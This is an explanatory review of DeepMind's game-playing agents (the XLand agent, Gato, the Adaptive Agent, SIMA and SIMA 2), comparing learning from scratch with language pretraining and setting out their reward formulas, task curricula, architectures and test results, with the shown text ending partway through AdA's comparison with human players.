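# Game-playing agents between learning from scratch and language pretraining: XLand, the Adaptive Agent, Gato, SIMA and SIMA 2

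## What are these agents, and where do they stand between learning from scratch and pretraining?

Between 2021 and 2025 DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory (Google DeepMind since 2023), built a series of agents that play video games and carry out tasks in simulated 3D worlds. An agent here is a program that repeatedly receives an observation, such as the image on the screen, and outputs an action, such as a key press. Most earlier game-playing agents mastered one game each, but DeepMind wanted agents that could cope with many games and tasks, including some they had not been trained on.

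*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presented the first of these agents, the XLand agent, and the simulated playground it is named after and trained in. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) presented the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which trained in an enlarged XLand. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent), which follows written instructions in commercial video games. Its successor, SIMA 2, has at its core a model from Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Google DeepMind introduced it in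 November 2025 in a blog post, *SIMA 2* (2025), followed by a technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025).

The XLand agent began as a network of random numbers and learned only from its own play, while SIMA 2 began as a network already trained on internet-scale collections of text and images. These starting points reflect two general ways of building a capable AI system, learning from scratch and pretraining.

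### Two starting points

DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero is the standard example of learning from scratch. It starts with no knowledge of a game except the rules. This is usually called learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate", a term also used in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero's neural network begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. The program then plays against itself, at first more or less at random. A search procedure uses the network to look several moves ahead, and the results of finished games correct the network's estimates of who is winning. Better estimates improve the search, which produces better games to learn from. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

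However, AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. DeepMind also started from this limitation in 2021. Its blog post introducing XLand, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), says that AlphaZero could not take up another game without repeating the whole learning process.

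A large language model such as Gemini is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, often with images as well. It then learns by trial and error. For example, the model writes many answers to a mathematics problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. This second stage is much like AlphaZero's training, except that the model can already write sentences and do arithmetic, so some of its early attempts succeed and can be rewarded. A network with random weights would produce random characters and almost never reach a correct answer.

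This kind of knowledge is not enough on its own to play games. *SIMA 2* notes that language models learn mainly from static data and are not trained to take actions or understand their consequences. A model that summarises legal documents well may still fail to steer a character across a cluttered room.

Researchers have combined the two approaches in many ways. According to the SIMA team, early agents for robots and 3D worlds learned from scratch and largely failed outside their training settings. Researchers then added pretrained image networks, later pretrained representations of words and sentences, and eventually built agents from entire pretrained models. DeepMind's own five agents followed this sequence much less closely.

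### The basic concepts

A **policy** is the function that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. In all five agents, the policy is a neural network. Given an image of a corridor with a door on the left, it might assign a high probability to turning left and a low one to jumping. The agent then samples its action from those probabilities.

A **reward** is a number that scores what the agent has achieved. In XLand the reward at each time step is either 0 or 1. If the goal is to be near a purple cube, the agent earns 1 for every step it spends near the cube and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy so that actions which lead to more reward become more likely. For an XLand match, the quantity that training tries to raise is the expected value of

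γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The sum runs over 900 steps, or two minutes of play. Nobody shows the agent how to get to the cube. It has to come across the cube through its own attempts, and as long as it never does, the reward gives it nothing to learn from. The reward also need not be among the agent's inputs. The XLand agent's observations leave it out, although the training algorithm uses it.

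**Behavioural cloning** trains a policy by imitation instead of trial and error. Software records the screen and every key press while people play a game, and the policy learns to output the action that the person took. For example, players given the instruction "go to the campfire" might turn towards the fire and walk. For each recorded moment, training raises log π(a | o, g), the logarithm of the probability that the policy π assigns to the player's action a, given the observations o and the instruction g. This requires no reward, which is convenient in commercial video games because they are not designed to report whether a player has completed an arbitrary instruction. Each running copy of such a game also occupies a graphics processor, so Abi Raad and colleagues could not run the hundreds or thousands of parallel copies that RL experiments often use. However, plain cloning depends on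 the quality of the recordings and cannot discover that a different action would have worked better.

**Pretraining** means training a network on large collections of text, images or video before it learns to act. **Fine-tuning** means training an existing network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A network pretrained on millions of captioned photographs may already be able to recognize the drawn trees in a Viking survival game. During fine-tuning on recorded play, it would then mainly need to learn which keys and mouse movements cut them down.

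A **goal-conditioned** agent receives a description of its current goal as an input, whereas a chess program has its goal built in. A single goal-conditioned network can therefore look for a purple cube in one match and hide from an opponent in the next. If the description is a sentence in ordinary language, the agent is language-conditioned. XLand's goals are instead logical formulas that combine predicates, which are simple statements about the state of the world, as in "hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)". Longer formulas can offer several such options joined by "or". A computer can check at every step whether a formula is true, which makes automatic reward possible. An instruction such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", one of Abi Raad and colleagues' examples, has no such ready-made check.

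**Zero-shot** testing means testing an agent on something it has not trained on or practiced. For example, DeepMind kept capture the flag out of the XLand agent's training and then had the agent play it. How new a test is depends on what the developers withheld. A held-out task is missing from training but may take place in an environment the agent has trained in, so that only the combination of controls and object types is new. A held-out environment is an entire game or world in which the agent has never trained to act, with its own graphics, menus and rules. Some tests of new tasks are not zero-shot because the developers first fine-tune the agent on demonstrations or give it several attempts in a row. During those attempts its weights stay fixed, so it can improve only by using its memory of earlier ones.

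### The five agents compared

The table lists the agents in order of publication. Meta-reinforcement learning, in AdA's row, trains an agent by RL on many tasks, with several attempts at each, so that it learns how to learn a new task. Genie 3, in the last row, is a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image.

| Agent | Year | Pretrained parts | How it learned to act | How the goal reaches it | Novelty in the tests |
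|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent | 2021 | None | RL on automatically generated tasks | Logical formula built from predicates | Held-out tasks: new worlds and games within XLand, some of them designed by hand |
| Gato | 2022 | None beforehand; text and image data formed 14.7% of a single training mix | Supervised copying of recorded behaviour, mostly from RL agents | By default, a demonstration at the start of its input | Four held-out control tasks, after fine-tuning on demonstrations; robot stacking with new block shapes |
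| Adaptive Agent (AdA) | 2023 | None | Meta-reinforcement learning, with early guidance from a smaller agent that had itself learned from scratch | Encoded formula in a synthetic language | Held-out tasks within an enlarged XLand, with one or more attempts |
| SIMA | 2024 | Two vision models; the language encoder started from scratch | Behavioural cloning of human play, without RL | Free-form written instruction | Held-out environments, zero-shot |
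| SIMA 2 | 2025 | A complete Gemini Flash-Lite model | Fine-tuning, mostly on human play, followed by RL | Written instruction, optionally with images or sketches | Held-out games, including ASKA and Minecraft, and worlds generated by Genie 3 |

AdA came out after Gato but used no text or image data, so the agents did not rely steadily more on language and pretraining over time.

XLand's agents receive their goals as logical formulas, as defined by Stooke and colleagues. DeepMind's blog post calls this input "a text description of their goal", which causes some of the confusion because it sounds like an instruction in English. AdA's goals are also written in what *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* calls a "synthetic language". Neither agent was trained on English, so neither could have used an instruction such as "please fetch the purple ball".

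"Pretraining" also has more than one meaning. The Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA as "pre-trained", meaning that it was trained with RL on a very large range of XLand tasks. Reed and colleagues use the term for Gato's main training run, in which a single network learned from a mix of text, images and recorded control data, with control data making up 85.3 per cent. Gato therefore did not start from a finished language model, as SIMA 2 did. It also does not depend mainly on language to identify its task. Several of its tasks share the same body, the same kind of observation and the same controls, so the network needs some clue as to which one it faces. In the control experiments, that clue was by default a recording of a successful attempt. Some of Gato's training environments, including BabyAI's grid worlds, contained written instructions.

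The first SIMA is probably the most misleading case, because it takes instructions in plain English but has no pretrained language model. Its pretrained parts were for vision. SPARC matches details of images with text, and Phenaki predicts video. SIMA's instruction encoder learned English from the annotated gameplay, and *SIMA 2* gives this as the reason the agent could follow only instructions within the vocabulary of those annotations. SIMA also learned to act entirely by imitation. Of the five agents, only SIMA 2 combines a pretrained language model with RL of its own.

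As the share of pretraining rose, the training method, data and network size also changed. The method went from RL to supervised copying, back to RL, then to imitating people, and finally to imitation followed by RL. Each final-generation XLand agent learned from 200 billion steps of experience generated during training, whereas Gato learned from roughly 1.5 trillion tokens (small units of data) of recorded control, and SIMA learned from human play in more than ten environments. AdA had at most 533 million parameters, or weights, and Gato had about 1.2 billion.

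The tests differ so much that scores from different reports cannot be compared directly. Stooke and colleagues measured the XLand agent against the best mixture of agents they had trained so far, and Reed and colleagues measured Gato against the specialist agents that had produced its data. The two SIMA reports count completed instructions, as judged by humans or by software that reads the game's state or the text on the screen. Even these two reports are not directly comparable, because the SIMA team made the tests considerably harder for SIMA 2 and had to rerun the first SIMA on the new version. The rerun compares both agents on the same tasks, but it cannot separate the effects of the new language model, the added RL and the larger training data. Measuring what each contributed requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest the same.

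## How did XLand produce agents that could play games they had never met?

The XLand agent relied on a very large supply of tasks instead of human recordings or a pretrained network. DeepMind saw the lack of varied training tasks as a major reason earlier RL agents could not apply their skills to other games, so its researchers built XLand to generate tasks automatically. Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from roughly 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

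Variety alone would not have been enough, because a network with random weights earns no reward on most tasks and so learns nothing from them. Much of the training method therefore involves choosing which tasks an agent should practise, and when.

### Tasks, goals and rewards

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players. Stooke and colleagues write it as

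x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

Here w is the world at the start of the match, gᵢ is the goal of player i, and π₂ to πₙ are the policies of the co-players. The learning agent is player 1. Its policy is not in the formula because the formula describes the task that the policy is applied to.

A world is a walled arena with floors at several heights, ramps between them, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. A program assembles the floor plan from tiles, and even an arena of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds, while the tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds before returning it to its starting position. A game's difficulty can also depend heavily on the co-players, since holding the yellow sphere is easy when the opponent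 never moves but much harder when the opponent is trying to hold it too.

XLand builds its goals from four relations. "Near" means within one metre, "on" means touching a floor of a given colour, and "see" and "hold" have their ordinary meanings. These relations yield 212 predicates when applied to nine objects, two players and five floor colours. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, options joined by "or" form a goal, and any predicate can be negated. With three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10¹⁸ distinct goals.

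The reward for a goal g in a state s is

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ(s) equals 1 if predicate j of option i is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The minimum does the work of "and", since a single false predicate brings an option down to 0. The maximum does the work of "or", since one satisfied option is enough.

For example, a goal might have two options. Option A is "hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)". Option B is "see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)". The table shows the reward in three states.

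| State | Option A | Option B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries the purple sphere, far from the yellow one. The opponent is out of sight and holds nothing. | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1) = 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 |
| The agent has carried the purple sphere to the yellow one. The opponent is still out of sight and holds nothing. | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0, 1) = 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| The agent has dropped the purple sphere and watches the opponent carry the yellow one away. | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 |

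If the opponent in the last state let go of the yellow sphere while still in view, option B would become true and the reward would return to 1. A match lasts 900 steps, so the total reward before discounting is between 0 and 900.

The agent receives its own goal but not its co-players' goals. It can't see its reward either, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded. To check whether the network represents this, Stooke and colleagues grouped its internal activity into clusters. They could tell from the cluster alone whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

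### A network built around the goal

At each step the agent receives a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels and a few readings about any object it is holding. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, processes these inputs without access to the goal. An attention module then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of this memory. A small extra predictor estimates which of the goal's predicates are currently true.

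The researchers named the module GOAT, for "goal attention". Its design relies on a simple fact about "or". An agent that may do either A or B can always just do A, so the best achievable score on the whole goal is at least as high as the best achievable score on any one option:

V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ)

V* is the expected total reward under the best possible policy. GOAT estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it pursues the whole goal, and how much if it pursues each option alone. If the estimate is 200 for the whole goal but 300 for option A, the agent is making poor use of its choices, and GOAT shifts its internal state towards the one it would have if option A were its only goal. In the trained agent, the estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as the estimate for every option about 90 per cent of the time.

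An RL algorithm called V-MPO adjusts the network's weights. It compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted. It then selects the half of the actions in each batch that did best relative to the predictions and makes them more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The value predictor receives the latest reward as an input, but the policy does not. This speeds up learning.

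### Choosing tasks the agent can learn from

Before a newly generated task enters training, the agent plays it ten times. A control policy that picks random actions also plays it ten times. The system accepts the task only if the results pass three tests:

- **The agent has not mastered it.** The chance that the agent scores above a threshold must be low. One possible setting rejects the task if any of the ten attempts scores more than 450.
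- **The agent's actions make a difference.** The agent must have a high chance of beating the control policy by some margin, for example by more than 2 points in all ten attempts.
- **Random play does badly.** The control policy's average must stay below a limit such as 5 points.

With these settings, training would include a task on which random play scores 0 and the agent scores between 20 and 60 every time. If the agent also scored 0 every time, the system would reject the task as too hard, and the same check removes impossible tasks. Once the agent could score 500 in one of ten attempts, the task would no longer qualify.

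Thresholds that help a beginner can hold back a stronger agent. The researchers therefore used population-based training, which trains several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. Every 100 million steps, the system checks for a pair in which one agent matches or beats the other across several measures of performance. The weaker agent then receives a copy of the stronger one's weights and settings, and each setting has a 50 per cent chance of a small random change.

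The accepted tasks became harder over the later generations, although no one had prescribed an order of difficulty. They had stronger opponents, more direct competition and fewer options to choose from.

### Five generations

Ordinary reward discourages a beginner from experimenting. An agent that happens to be in a rewarding state may lose the reward by touching anything, and it cannot see that it has lost it. For the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues replaced the ordinary reward with what they call self reward-play:

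|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

This method rewards the agent whenever its goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back. If the goal is to have the yellow sphere on the red floor, the agent gets a point for putting it there, another for taking it off, and another for putting it back. It learns to change the world on purpose, but not to keep a goal satisfied. After two generations, the best agent gained some reward in 91 per cent of the test tasks, although its scores on the harder ones were still low.

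Generations three to five trained on the ordinary reward. Every generation after the first used new networks, which learned partly through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. For the first 4 billion steps, an extra training term pulled the student's action probabilities towards those of the previous generation's best agent, but only when the student had not just received a reward. The student could therefore use the teacher's behaviour to find rewarding states while remaining free to find better ways of staying in them. The best agents from earlier generations also joined the pool of co-players.

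The teachers had also learned from random weights, so no agent in the chain learned from human play. A fifth-generation agent still drew on four earlier rounds of training, so it was not a single network learning alone from scratch.

### Why an average score would mislead

Rewards in XLand differ greatly from task to task. Suppose a good player can score 850 on a task that starts next to the target, but only 60 on one that requires carrying two objects across the arena. An agent that scores 850 and 0 averages 425. An agent that scores 700 and 60 averages 380, even though only the second agent can do both tasks.

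Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by the best result that a mixture of already trained agents could achieve on the same goal. They measured both the score and the best result against the most difficult co-players available. In the example, one agent's normalised scores are 100 and 0 per cent, and the other's are about 82 and 100 per cent.

A normalised average could still hide a few total failures, so the researchers sorted the scores from worst to best and read off percentiles. A 10th-percentile score of 80 per cent means that the agent reaches at least 80 per cent on nine-tenths of the tasks. They compared agents only on percentiles 0 to 50, so high scores on the easiest half of the tasks could not make up for failure on the rest. One agent counted as better only if it scored at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

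### What the final agent achieved

The test set paired 1,678 combinations of worlds and games with seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The fifth-generation agent gained some reward in 95 per cent of them. Its normalised score was 82 per cent at the 10th percentile, up from 23 per cent after the second generation, and 112 per cent at the median, up from 79. A score above 100 per cent means that the agent beat the earlier agents used as the baseline. The baseline includes no human scores, so such a score does not imply superhuman play.

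The researchers examined the remaining 5 per cent of tasks and concluded that no human could solve them either. Most required the agent to make an unwilling opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had placed the object out of reach. The agent gained some reward on every task that people can solve. However, satisfying the goal for one step out of 900 is enough to count, so the 10th-percentile score is better evidence of competence.

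The ablations show how much depended on the choice of tasks. In early training, the full method gained some reward on 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion steps. An agent without task selection or self reward-play learned no meaningful policy. For the later stage, the researchers trained agents for 20 billion steps and compared their 10th-percentile scores:

| Change to the method | Approximate loss |
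|---|---|
| Replace population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings | 20% |
| Also replace GOAT with a simpler network | a further 30% |
| Remove dynamic task generation | 65% |

The researchers removed GOAT from a system that already lacked population-based training, so the resulting drop in performance may not equal what GOAT adds to the complete method. Even so, dynamic task generation made the largest difference by a wide margin. A huge space of tasks was of little use without a way to find the small fraction the agent could learn from. Training over successive generations also helped. When the researchers let the fourth generation continue training for as long as the fifth, the fifth still performed better.

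### How the agent behaved in unfamiliar games

The team also designed 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. In one of these, capture the flag, each player must bring the opponent's cube back to its own base while its own cube is also there. The fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's base but often failed to find its way back. The fifth-generation agent usually made it back.

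In another match, the agent changed its plan. Its goal had three options, and it first set off to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, a yellow sphere came into view. Another option was to have the pyramid near that sphere. GOAT's estimate for this option jumped, and the agent carried the pyramid to the sphere instead. The internal estimates and the behaviour changed together, which is stronger evidence that the agent was really choosing between options than the behaviour alone would be.

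In the best-known case, a purple pyramid sat on a raised floor with no ramp, a layout the world generator could not produce during training. The agent searched around the block and began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. The slab may have landed there by luck rather than by design. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviours often appear accidental, though they recur consistently. The agent was far from reliable at building ramps, and it never gained any reward on the hand-made task "Tool Use Climb 1", which also requires using objects to reach a higher floor.

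The agent earned no reward on six of the 42 tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it tended to fall in and stay there. Training worlds never contained such traps, so it had not learned to avoid them. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps in a row. In "Make Follow Easy", the co-player follows the agent around, and the agent only has to lead it to a certain floor. The agent never discovered this, because that would have required experimenting with the other player's behaviour.

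### Fine-tuning on a new task

Some of these failures disappeared with a little practice. Stooke and colleagues trained the finished agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, on individual hand-made tasks. They compared it with a new network that trained on the same task for the same number of steps. As a share of the theoretical maximum of 900 points, the average scores were:

| Agent | Average score |
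|---|---|
| New network, 100 million steps on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent, after 100 million further steps | 77% |

The new network earned no reward on most of the tasks. The fine-tuned agent learned to lead its follower to the right floor in "Make Follow Easy".

The agents being compared had equal practice on the new task, but the XLand agent had already trained for some 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second, that earlier training would take more than six weeks. The experiment shows that broad training, once done, can be reused, much as developers reuse a pretrained language model, and that such pretraining does not require text or human data. It does not show that learning a single task this way requires less total training.

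### How general is "generally capable"?

The claim of general capability depends on what was new in the tests. The system rejected any training game that matched a test game, even if the objects had different colours, and it also kept the test worlds out of training, so the agent had not memorised its answers. However, all the games shared the same physics, controls, objects and goal language, so the tests used held-out tasks but not held-out environments.

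Agents never played hide and seek in training, but they did receive the seeker's goal, "see(me, opponent)", in games where the other player had a goal other than hiding. Since an agent never sees its co-player's goal, the seeker's instructions were familiar and only the opponent's evasive behaviour was new.

The researchers saved 13 copies of the final agent at different stages of training and had every pair play hide and seek in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were generally better at both hiding and seeking. They had never practised the game or played against one another, so the relevant skills must have transferred from other games. The agent also coped when the researchers changed its goal mid-match.

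The tests do not show how the agent would fare in a world with other controls, other kinds of objects or rules that the goal language cannot express. Even within XLand, the agent is told exactly what earns the reward, whereas some rules in the later XLand 2.0 are hidden from the player. DeepMind appropriately limits its claim, describing the agents as starting to be generally capable "within this task space".

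### Kinetix and later work from scratch

Outside researchers have had little chance to examine these results because DeepMind did not release XLand's code. *BuilderBench* (2025), a block-building benchmark for agents, still lists XLand as closed source and not readily available to academics. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) at the University of Oxford developed an open alternative, *Kinetix*, in which they trained an agent from scratch on tens of millions of random two-dimensional physics puzzles.

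Every XLand player has the same body and controls, but in Kinetix the agent may control a car, a walking figure or a random arrangement of shapes with motors and thrusters, depending on the level. XLand's goals differ, while the goal in Kinetix is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The Kinetix agent receives exact positions and velocities instead of an image.

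Like XLand, Kinetix depends on selecting useful tasks. The researchers first measure p, the agent's success rate on a random level, and then favour levels with a high value of

p(1 − p)

This equals 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves a tenth of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. This single formula serves a similar purpose to XLand's adjustable thresholds. Two other well-known methods of choosing levels did no better than random sampling.

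After 5 billion steps, Matthews and colleagues tested the agent on 74 handmade levels. It solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones zero-shot, but improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. They suggest that larger random levels are more often unsolvable, which gives the agent less useful experience. If so, generating tasks at random becomes less efficient as the tasks get harder.

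Fine-tuning again helped more than zero-shot play would suggest. In the level "Car-Ramp", a car must first back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in 1 billion steps, because backing away lowers its reward at first. The general agent succeeded about 5 per cent of the time without practice on the level. RL could reinforce those few successes, and a small amount of fine-tuning made the agent reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that such cases were rare. Fine-tuning succeeded where training from scratch failed completely on 2 of the 74 levels. On one large level, fine-tuning was slower than training from scratch.

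During long training, RL agents often stop improving well short of the best possible score, a problem that XLand's generations also addressed. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in PPO, the RL algorithm that Kinetix uses. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy. If the batch is small and the update is large, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. Running more simulations at once makes the batches more reliable and also limits the updates.

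Agents trained on Kinetix with standard settings stopped improving after fewer than 10 billion steps. With more than a million parallel simulations, the agent kept improving up to one trillion steps, five times the experience of a final-generation XLand agent. Beukman and colleagues conclude that such plateaus can occur because updates are too large for the data they are based on, even when the network could still learn more.

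## How does the Adaptive Agent learn a new task within minutes?

The finished XLand agent needed further training to master some unfamiliar tasks. The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, improves at a new task without further training because it remembers its earlier attempts. Six attempts take at most four minutes of game time.

To produce such an agent, DeepMind changed the tasks and the training. The rules of a task in XLand 2.0 may be hidden from the player, so even a good player often cannot solve it reliably on the first attempt. The training rewards the agent over a series of attempts instead of a single match.

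### Rules that the player has to discover

In the original XLand, a purple cube could move or briefly disappear but never turned into anything else. XLand 2.0 adds **production rules**, which transform objects. A rule has a condition, such as "near(yellow sphere, black cube)", and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces the old ones.

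The goals are simpler than before. Each is a single predicate or its negation, and much of the difficulty comes from the rules. If the goal is to hold a black cube in a world that contains none, the player has to find out how to make one.

A program generates each single-player task by working backwards from the goal. It adds a chain of rules, in one to four steps, that the player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up a necessary object and leave only useless ones. A player who triggers a dead-end rule may be unable to succeed until the world resets.

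Finally, the program can hide an entire rule, one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or only the relation between the objects. If it hides the relation, the player might know that the yellow sphere and the black cube do something together, but not whether they have to touch or just be in sight of each other. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* puts the number of possible tasks at 10⁴⁰ or more.

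Unlike the first XLand agent's policy, AdA also receives its most recent reward as an input, so it has direct evidence of whether an experiment has worked.

### Why repeated attempts teach the agent to learn

A **trial** is one attempt at a task and lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, except that the player may face a different direction. An **episode** is a series of k trials at the same task. AdA's memory carries over from one trial to the next and clears only at the end of the episode. Some papers swap the two words. In *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical RL, a trial consists of several episodes.

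Training tries to raise the expected value of the discounted reward over the whole episode:

Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ Σₜ₌₁ᵀ γ^((j−1)T + t) · r(j, t)

Here r(j, t) is the reward at step t of trial j, T is the number of steps in a trial, and γ is the discount factor. The sum continues across trials, so reward in the third trial counts in favour of an action in the first. Training can therefore make an action more likely if it reveals a hidden rule, even when it brings no immediate reward.

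The benefit of memory is easy to calculate in "3 spheres jumbled", one of DeepMind's hand-made tasks. Only one of three spheres creates the goal object when held, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. A player without memory has a 1/3 chance in each trial, so it can expect one success in three trials. A player who remembers earlier trials has a 1/3 chance in the first, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third, so it can expect two.

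The right sphere in one task may be the wrong one in the next, so storing a fixed answer in the network's weights would not work. The weights can instead store a procedure, such as trying an object and then repeating the choice or switching, depending on the result. Meta-reinforcement learning is named after this learned way of learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context improvement" for the rise in performance as the memory fills with information about the task.

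### From exploration to refinement

"Wrong Pair Disappears" is one of the tasks that DeepMind kept out of training. The player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Two completely hidden rules apply. One creates the cube from a certain pair of objects, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The world also has limited visibility and drops that the player can go down but not back up.

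In episodes of one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations of objects and finds either the solution or the dead end. Once it has found the pair that works, it goes to those objects more directly in later trials and combines them correctly. The black cube then appears earlier, which leaves more time to collect reward for holding it. With eight trials, AdA scores nearly as well in the last one as a copy fine-tuned on the hand-made tasks.

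DeepMind calls this "hypothesis-driven exploration". The behaviour fits that description, but AdA does not seem to plan its experiments very far ahead. The agent receives the number of remaining trials as an input, so with eight trials to come, it might do better to give up some reward in the first one to explore more. However, across the test tasks, AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether the episode had one trial or eight. The researchers suggest that this may be the best policy in XLand 2.0, or that their training discouraged more patient exploration by counting the reward from every trial and discounting later reward.

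### The memory

At each step, AdA combines the image, the goal, the visible rules, its last action and reward, and the time remaining into one list of numbers. It feeds these lists into a Transformer-XL, a network that uses attention to find relevant information from earlier steps. Each of the network's six layers caches its inputs from the previous 300 steps.

The effective memory is longer than 300 steps because the layers build on one another. The top layer can look back 300 steps at the output of the layer below, and the oldest of those outputs already contains information from another 300 steps before. With six layers, the theoretical reach is

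6 × 300 = 1,800 steps

The game runs at 30 frames a second and AdA sees every fourth frame, so it takes 7.5 steps a second. A 40-second trial has 300 steps, and the longest training episode, with six such trials, has exactly 1,800. A test with 13 trials of this length has 3,900 steps, and by the end the first seven trials are beyond even the theoretical reach of AdA's memory.

Each layer can directly access only as many past steps as one long trial contains. Older information has to be passed up through the layers and may be lost on the way. This probably explains why AdA performed better with an effective memory of 4,200 steps than with 1,800, even in episodes of five trials, which have at most 1,500 steps. The longer memory gave each layer direct access to 700 steps instead of 300.

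### The training algorithm, the curricula and the teacher

AdA learns with an RL algorithm called Muesli. It trains the network to predict rewards, future value and its own action probabilities, both for the current step and for the next four. Muesli also calculates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action seems than the policy's average. It then moves the policy towards

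π_new(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(A(a))

where A(a) is the advantage after rescaling and clipping. Suppose two actions are equally likely and have advantages of +1 and −1. Their new target probabilities are about 88 and 12 per cent. Clipping keeps a single extreme estimate from taking over the policy.

As in the original XLand, most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the researchers tested two automatic curricula. One of them, **no-op filtering**, adapts the XLand agent's method of selecting tasks, using a policy that does nothing as the control. For a task to be selected, AdA's scores over its ten plays must also vary, and no more than five of those scores may reach 40 per cent of the trial's duration.

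**Prioritised level replay** (PLR) keeps an archive of 1,000 promising tasks. A fifth of the time, it takes a task from the archive for training. Otherwise it evaluates a new task, which replaces the weakest one in a full archive if it looks more promising. The measure of promise is the average size of the agent's prediction error:

|rₜ + γv(t+1) − v(t)|

Here v is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. If the agent expected 40, then received 1 and now expects 60 more, the error is about 21 when γ is close to 1. PLR uses only errors from the last trial of an episode, because large errors are normal while the agent is still exploring. Large errors after several attempts suggest that the agent has not yet understood the task and probably has more to learn from it.

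Large networks also needed help early in training, so AdA spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly through distillation, a method the later XLand agents had also used. AdA's teacher, however, was smaller than its student. The teacher's Transformer had 23 million parameters, while the largest AdA's had 265 million. When both sizes were trained for 22 billion steps without a teacher, the large network did much worse than the small one, but with a teacher it was clearly better.

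A student of the same size as its teacher outperformed it even when the researchers counted both agents' training towards the student's total, so the benefit did not come only from the teacher's extra practice. They suspect that a new network forms poor internal representations early in training, which are then hard to correct. A third generation brought a further but smaller improvement.

### Results on held-out tasks

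The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on episodes of one to six trials. The researchers tested it on 1,000 automatically generated tasks and 30 hand-made ones. None of the test games had appeared in training, and the automatically generated tasks also used new world layouts. Test episodes had 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials, so the two longest kinds were longer than any the agent had trained on.

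The researchers scored only the last trial, dividing its reward by that of an AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score that rises with the number of trials therefore means that the agent learned during the episode. AdA improved on more than 80 per cent of the automatically generated tasks. The second trial brought the largest gain, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials. On its first attempt, AdA still did as well as an agent trained only on single trials.

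A second version of AdA was trained partly on tasks in which two players share a goal. It improved with practice on almost 90 per cent of the cooperative test tasks. In one hand-made task, a wall separates the players, who have to pass three objects over it in a particular order. After several trials, two copies of AdA learned to coordinate their movements and divide the work.

### The comparison with people

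One hundred people also played the 30 hand-made tasks, after completing 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the game's mechanics. People cannot forget a task and start it afresh, so each person played each task with only one number of trials: 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8. This gave an average of about 19 results per combination of task and number of trials.

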